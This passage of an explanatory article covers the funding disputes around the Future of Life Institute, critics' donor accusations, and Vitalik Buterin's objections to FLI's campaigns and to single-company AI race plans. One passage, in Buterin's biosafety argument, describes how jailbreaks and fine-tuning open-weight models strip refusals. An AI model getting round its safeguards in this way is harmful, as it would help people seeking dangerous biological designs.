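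Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the "propaganda money" had worked. In China, 83% of respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in too many ways for that gap to measure the effect of donations. A better test would be to compare the United States with other rich democracies where these donors spend little. If people there are just as wary, American philanthropists are probably not the cause.

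Sacks's theory also does not easily explain which fears people have. Adelstein pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, not extinction, and the Seismic Foundation's research on public concerns found much the same. Years of warnings about extinction are an unlikely source of those fears. This defence is weaker for 2026, when FLI began advertising about jobs and childhood.

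A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy replied that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed "unprecedented risks", and that the organisation supported nonpartisan work on both. Adelstein answered more directly that wealthy people's agreement that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". His logic is right, though voters may still reasonably want to know who paid for an advert.

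Sacks, who came to the White House from the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, did not object to political money in general. In March 2026 he welcomed Innovation Council Action, a group that claimed to have $100 million to promote Trump's AI agenda. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, led the group. Almost three months later, it had done surprisingly little in public, according to Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push*.

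### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI suspected a different billionaire. In 2025 it sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to nonprofits, including FLI, that had criticised its plan to become a for-profit company or had pushed for AI regulation. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, an October 2025 article, reports at least seven recipients, including Encode and Ekō, which both later attended FLI's New Orleans meeting.

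In many of the subpoenas, OpenAI asked whether Elon Musk funded the group or was involved with it. OpenAI also asked for documents about Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to Gizmodo, citing the San Francisco Standard. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project said OpenAI had demanded all of his organisation's communications with journalists.

The Decoder reported that Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, defended the demands as part of the company's lawsuit with Musk. Encode had sided with Musk early in the case, and Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know about conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. In another article, The Decoder called the suspected link to Musk unsubstantiated.

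One technology article, republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, linked Encode to Musk because Encode had filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit and had received money from FLI, "where Musk is an advisor". The second link is misleading because the money FLI gave Encode came indirectly from Buterin's tokens, not from Musk.

It was more reasonable to ask FLI itself about Musk. He was its first large donor, he gave again in 2021, and he signed its 2023 letter calling for a pause. OpenAI was also collecting evidence for a dispute with Musk, so its lawyers had little reason to ask about anyone else. Still, Bordelon had identified Buterin as FLI's largest donor a year and a half before the subpoenas made the news, and people kept explaining FLI by pointing to Musk, its most famous donor. Expo and VICE had done the same in 2023, when they put Musk in their headlines about the Swedish newspaper.

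Suspicion about hidden money went beyond the subpoenas. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* describes an insinuation in California, made without evidence, that one AI safety group was secretly passing money through another. FLI's use of donor-advised funds makes it harder for its allies to disprove such claims.

### The Bull Moose Project and Build American AI

In 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, published a report on the money behind AI safety, and the New York Post covered it. The coverage put Coefficient Giving at the centre of a "tight network of donors" that had spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. According to the passage reproduced in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, the network had given more than $611 million to political candidates, groups that do not disclose their donors, and AI safety organisations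 "such as Future of Life Institute".

The larger figures can't be for AI safety alone. Weiss-Blatt's total for the whole field was $2.88 billion, and even that seems to count some money more than once. The $5.9 billion probably includes much of what Coefficient has spent on unrelated causes, such as global health. The pledges may include promises by people at Anthropic, whose political spending is the report's main subject.

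The description of FLI is also wrong. Open Philanthropy gave FLI $1.9 million in grants up to 2020, but Buterin's gift was worth about 350 times as much on paper. The passage does not name Buterin. Its "tight network" may be meant to include him, but readers would conclude that FLI depended on Moskovitz. FLI faced this accusation even though it had the independent money that was supposed to prevent it.

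The Post quoted Nathan Leamer, who runs a group called Build American AI, complaining that a "huge ecosystem" was spreading fear of AI without caring about the results. The result that worried Leamer most was the United States falling behind its rivals. According to Pixel Envy, the Post did not disclose who funded Leamer's group.

Build American AI gets its money from Leading the Future, the super PAC network backed by Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz. Other donors to the network include the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity. Build American AI started a $10 million campaign for a single national AI policy.

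In April 2026 a marketing agency working for Build American AI offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 per video to talk about China and AI. The agency wanted influencers with left-leaning audiences, and the videos would not have disclosed who was paying, according to *The Influence Machine*. FLI put its name on its adverts, so it did much better on disclosure than the people who accused the movement of running a hidden campaign.

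The Bull Moose Project itself shares an address and has financial ties with the Conservative Partnership Institute. Trump's former chief of staff oversees the institute, and Trump gave it $1 million. Pixel Envy describes the whole dispute as a fight over whether OpenAI or Anthropic will get to write AI policy, which fits the super PACs much better than FLI.

Journalism projects have faced the same charge. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* targets Tarbell, whose fellows have worked at NBC News, Bloomberg and The Guardian. The article traces Tarbell's money to Open Philanthropy and then to Moskovitz, whom it calls "a left-wing tech billionaire" and one of the country's largest Democratic donors. FLI also funds Tarbell, with $150,000.

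### Whom the critics name

| Critic | Date | Donors named | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New American | 2023 | Moskovitz and Tuna | A rich couple pays for policy staff |
| Bordelon, in Politico | March 2024 | Buterin | A little-known group has a fortune |
| OpenAI, in its subpoenas | 2025 | Musk and Zuckerberg | Competitors may be paying OpenAI's critics |
| Weiss-Blatt | By November 2025 | Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried | A few donors created the movement |
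| Sacks | November 2025 | Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried | Their money made the public distrust AI |
| The Dossier | 2025 or 2026 | Moskovitz and Tuna | A billionaire pays for frightening news |
| Bull Moose Project and the New York Post | 2026 | Moskovitz, with people at Anthropic | One network pays for politicians and AI safety groups |
| Leading the Future and Build American AI | 2025–26 | Nobody | A "vast force" or "huge ecosystem" wants to slow AI down |

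Five of the eight critics name Moskovitz, and two name Buterin. Only Bordelon made Buterin the main subject, and he was reporting, not campaigning. Eight examples are too few to be a proper sample, and they leave out social media, where Buterin complained that people often brought up his donation. But they include the attacks with the most money or political power behind them.

Buterin's emergence as a second patron therefore did little to weaken the charge that one rich donor was behind AI safety. Some critics added him to their list of donors, and others ignored him. Moskovitz was a better target because he funds far more organisations and his gifts to Democrats let Republicans treat AI safety as a partisan project. Buterin's gift may have helped more with allies than with critics, since a conservative group such as the Institute for Family Studies could take FLI's money without having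 to explain why it was taking Moskovitz's.

The political critics could easily have attacked FLI over cryptocurrency money, since its fortune came from a joke coin and some of the coin's buyers lost their savings. None made this their main charge, probably because so many of their allies were in the same business. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, according to Fortune (2025). Fairshake helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Andreessen Horowitz invests heavily in cryptocurrency, and Sacks handled cryptocurrency for the White House. White found that AI and cryptocurrency committees mostly spent in the same races in the 2026 midterms. The only cryptocurrency donor these critics liked to mention was Bankman-Fried, whom the industry had already disowned.

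The complaint about cryptocurrency came instead from the cryptocurrency press. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires* warned traders about "philanthropy dumps", in which a charity sells so many donated memecoins that the price falls. It also predicted that donors would demand clearer reports on how charities sell such gifts. The point about reporting is a fair criticism of FLI, which has never published an account of its sale, but it has nothing to do with AI policy.

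### FLI's replies

FLI has answered mostly on its website, and its denials have become more specific. An earlier version of its finances page ruled out donations from big technology companies and from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. The current version names Anthropic and "Elon Musk's SpaceXAI" as examples, and adds that FLI takes no money from any government, foreign or domestic. FLI doesn't explain these additions, but they match recent accusations quite closely. OpenAI had asked about Musk, and the Bull Moose report had dealt with Anthropic and a supposed "China connection".

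FLI has also changed its description of Tallinn, from the one exception to its rule about donors to someone who "takes part in decisions as one of five directors". The facts are the same, but the new wording makes his influence sound more ordinary.

In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) denies any affiliation with effective altruism or with longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future should be a moral priority. This is true of FLI today, but it received early money from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and InfluenceWatch also lists Founders Pledge, an effective altruist group, among its donors. Calling FLI a creation of effective altruism is an exaggeration, though the movement did help to fund it.

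All of FLI's work in 2025, including its grants, cost less than half of what Leading the Future raised that year. This comparison with the industry's spending helps FLI, but it does not answer the complaint that a handful of people decide how to spend a fortune. At FLI, those people also choose who sits on the board.

While Buterin and FLI seemed to agree, it was hard for outsiders to check FLI's claim that he does not influence its positions. In March 2026, outsiders learned that the two disagreed.

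### Buterin's statement

Buterin posted a long statement about FLI on X on 13 March 2026, nine days after FLI published the Pro-Human AI Declaration and about a month after its television adverts began. He opened by saying that people often mentioned his donation while "connecting me to various policy actions that they take" (EtherWorld, *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation*). He wanted to make clear that he did not run FLI or agree with everything it did. He had also raised his objections with FLI directly several times, according to Ergin (2026).

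Buterin wrote that FLI had turned from the broad roadmap it showed him in 2021 to large political and cultural campaigns about AI. The change mattered more because the proceeds were unexpectedly large. A donor who thinks he is giving at most $25 million to a research-minded charity may not think hard about what it would do in politics with twenty times as much.

The scale of the money was one of Buterin's main worries. Bitcoinist quotes him as writing that coordinated political action with large pools of money "can easily lead to unintended outcomes". It could solve problems in a way that was "both authoritarian and fragile", even if nobody intended that. A group with enough money can win a law without persuading the people who have to live under it. Governments may then need force to keep the law in place, and a richer opponent may be able to repeal it.

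This worry applies only partly to FLI. Its adverts called for regulation that large majorities already supported, and its opponents had more money. The worry applies more to FLI's demand for a ban on superintelligence, which would need strict enforcement in many countries. The ban was also popular in FLI's polls, but people who support it in principle may not accept the inspections and restrictions needed to enforce it.

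#### From fragile safeguards to a single AI company

Buterin's most detailed objection concerned biological weapons. He wrote that FLI's main approach to biosafety was to build guards into DNA synthesis machines and AI models, and he called this "a very fragile solution". Manufacturers can program the machines, which make DNA to order, to reject sequences that match known dangerous viruses, and AI companies can train their models to refuse to help someone design a virus.

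Users can get around a model's safeguards by jailbreaking it, which means tricking it with a cleverly worded request. With open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) are free to download, users can also fine-tune the model. This means training it further, for example on dangerous questions with full answers, until it stops refusing. The original developer cannot reverse this, because the changed copy is on someone else's computer.

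Buterin feared that governments relying on these guards would end up somewhere very bad:

1. If refusals are the main defence, every open-weight model is a gap in it, so governments decide to ban open-source AI.
2. Only a few companies can then legally offer powerful models, and governments have to choose which ones to trust.
3. Governments back one "good-guy AI company" and stop everyone else from reaching the same level.
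4. Countries and companies that lose out treat the favoured company as a threat and try to catch up or fight back.

Buterin summed up the last step by writing that such approaches "make the rest of the world your enemy". Each step is plausible, but none follows automatically. A government could require DNA companies to screen their orders without restricting AI models, and weak safeguards can still stop people with little skill or patience. Buterin's stronger point was his warning against "putting all your eggs into this strategy", since a government with other defences would have less reason to panic about open models.

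The argument works better as a warning than as a description of FLI. Biosecurity is not the main purpose of any of FLI's traceable grants, so the approach he criticised seems to be a small part of its funding. FLI has also never asked governments to put one company in charge. Its declaration opposes monopolies, and in November 2026 its leaders condemned Anthropic, the company with the best claim to the "good-guy" role. However, FLI could still help to bring about a result it doesn't want. If it convinces lawmakers that powerful AI is too dangerous for most people to have, they may conclude that a few licensed companies should have it.

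#### What he liked

Buterin still approved of some of FLI's work. He called the Pro-Human AI Declaration a "very good philosophical path forward" because it could unite people around the world behind his own main concerns, keeping humans in charge and preventing AI from concentrating power.

His praise fits poorly with the rest of his statement. The declaration came out of the political work he thought FLI should not have turned to, in which paid staff recruited unions, churches and broadcasters. It also demands a ban on superintelligence and criminal penalties for some executives, both of which would give governments more power. The word "philosophical" may explain the inconsistency, since Buterin could share the declaration's aims without supporting every law that FLI might base on it, just as the conference participants had endorsed only its "spirit".

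### What the disagreement changed

Buterin's statement had no visible effect on FLI's work. That same month, Florida's governor ordered state agencies to work with FLI. In September FLI put Sanders and Bannon on one stage, and in November it attacked Anthropic by name. Buterin had no legal way to stop any of this. FLI did not need to win back his approval, because its money was already in entities its own directors ran.

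Buterin had given the Future of Life Institute all the money at the start, so he could not withhold any when he later became unhappy with the institute. Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, paid in instalments and could stop. After it changed its mind in 2024, Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure had to look for new money.

Buterin's public disagreement with FLI is the best evidence for its claim that he does not set its positions, since a donor who controlled FLI would not have had to complain about it on X. But the same facts show that FLI's directors decide for themselves, and that a donor cannot hold them to a plan, even one FLI used to persuade him.

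People used the disagreement mostly to criticise FLI, although it should also have made FLI harder to present as a tool of a cryptocurrency billionaire. Bitcoinist ran a headline in which Buterin warned of an "Authoritarian" push by a nonprofit, but he had written only that such methods could lead to authoritarian results by accident. Bitcoinist also called the money a "war chest", as Malwa's headline did, and described FLI as an "AI lobbying shop", though lobbying is a very small part of FLI's budget.

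The political critics seem not to have used Buterin's public statement that FLI's methods might lead to authoritarian government, though such a statement from FLI's largest donor would have helped anyone campaigning against AI regulation. The Bull Moose report, which seems to have been published some weeks later, still came across as a story about Moskovitz and Anthropic. Its writers may not have known about the statement. But Buterin's argument would also have been awkward for them to use, because he feared a world run by one dominant American AI company at least as much as he feared regulation.

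### The essay on concentrated control

Buterin returned to that fear in *Contra Scott on SURA*, an essay he published on 28 November 2026. He was answering Scott Alexander, a blogger he had admired since his teens and counted among his top five heroes. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the idea that people at AI companies who think their employer is recklessly building something that could end the world should resign immediately and tell the media and governments why.

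Alexander opposed SURA because he wanted to keep another option open, which he called Plan C. Under this plan, the companies that care most about safety would build extremely powerful AI as fast as they can, to get there well before anyone else. They would then use their lead to make the AI safer and release it only when less careful competitors were about to catch up. If all the safety-minded staff had resigned, nobody would be left inside the companies to do this.

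Buterin compared Plan C with a much cruder argument for winning the AI race, made by an American technology entrepreneur. He found Alexander's plan far wiser and better intentioned, but argued that "functionally, the two plans amount to basically the exact same thing". In both, one side decides that it is the good side and races to become more powerful than everyone else.

EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) lists some of the conditions the plan depends on. The leading company would have to be able to align its AI, meaning make it reliably do what people intend, and keep its safety promises under intense competition. Rival companies would have to cooperate after falling behind. The plan also becomes dangerous if several companies follow it at once, because each regards itself as safe and the others as reckless, and so has a reason to speed up when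 another does.

Buterin doubted that the winners would share the benefits fairly. A company might promise to spread its wealth, but it would probably favour citizens of its own country, and people elsewhere would have no legal right to a share. This concern applies even if alignment goes well, because a safe AI could still leave most of the world dependent on a few executives and officials.

Defenders of Plan C can reasonably reply that if reckless companies will build superhuman AI regardless, safety-minded people who resign or slow down only make it more likely that the reckless ones win. Buterin's answer depends on a workable third option. He proposed releasing model weights publicly, spreading defences among many people and institutions, using cryptography to check what AI developers do, and having several countries oversee them. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global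 Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he also proposed splitting model weights, presumably so that no single holder can run a model alone. He had protected his Shiba Inu tokens similarly, by keeping half of the key in Canada.

He gave the whole essay only "medium confidence" and thought that anyone more confident about where AI was heading was "totally crazy".

In the essay, Buterin returned to the end of his March argument, where governments back one trusted company, but his target was no longer FLI. Ten days earlier, Tegmark and Aguirre had signed the MisAnthropic Statement, which accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety as cover for a race. Buterin and FLI now opposed the same strategy. He also complained that AI thinkers in the San Francisco area had gone from seeking large coalitions to seeking small ones. FLI, by contrast, had spent much of the year building the largest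 coalition it could.

Buterin and FLI still disagree most about open-weight models. Buterin wants capable models to be widely available, partly so that defenders everywhere can use them, and he argued against treating all Chinese open-weight developers as a single threat. FLI's proposed ban on superintelligence would be easier to enforce if a few companies held the most powerful models than if thousands of people had copies they could train further. Buterin would have to explain how to stop one of those people from building something catastrophic, and FLI would have to explain how to enforce its ban without creating the small group of licensed companies that they both fear.
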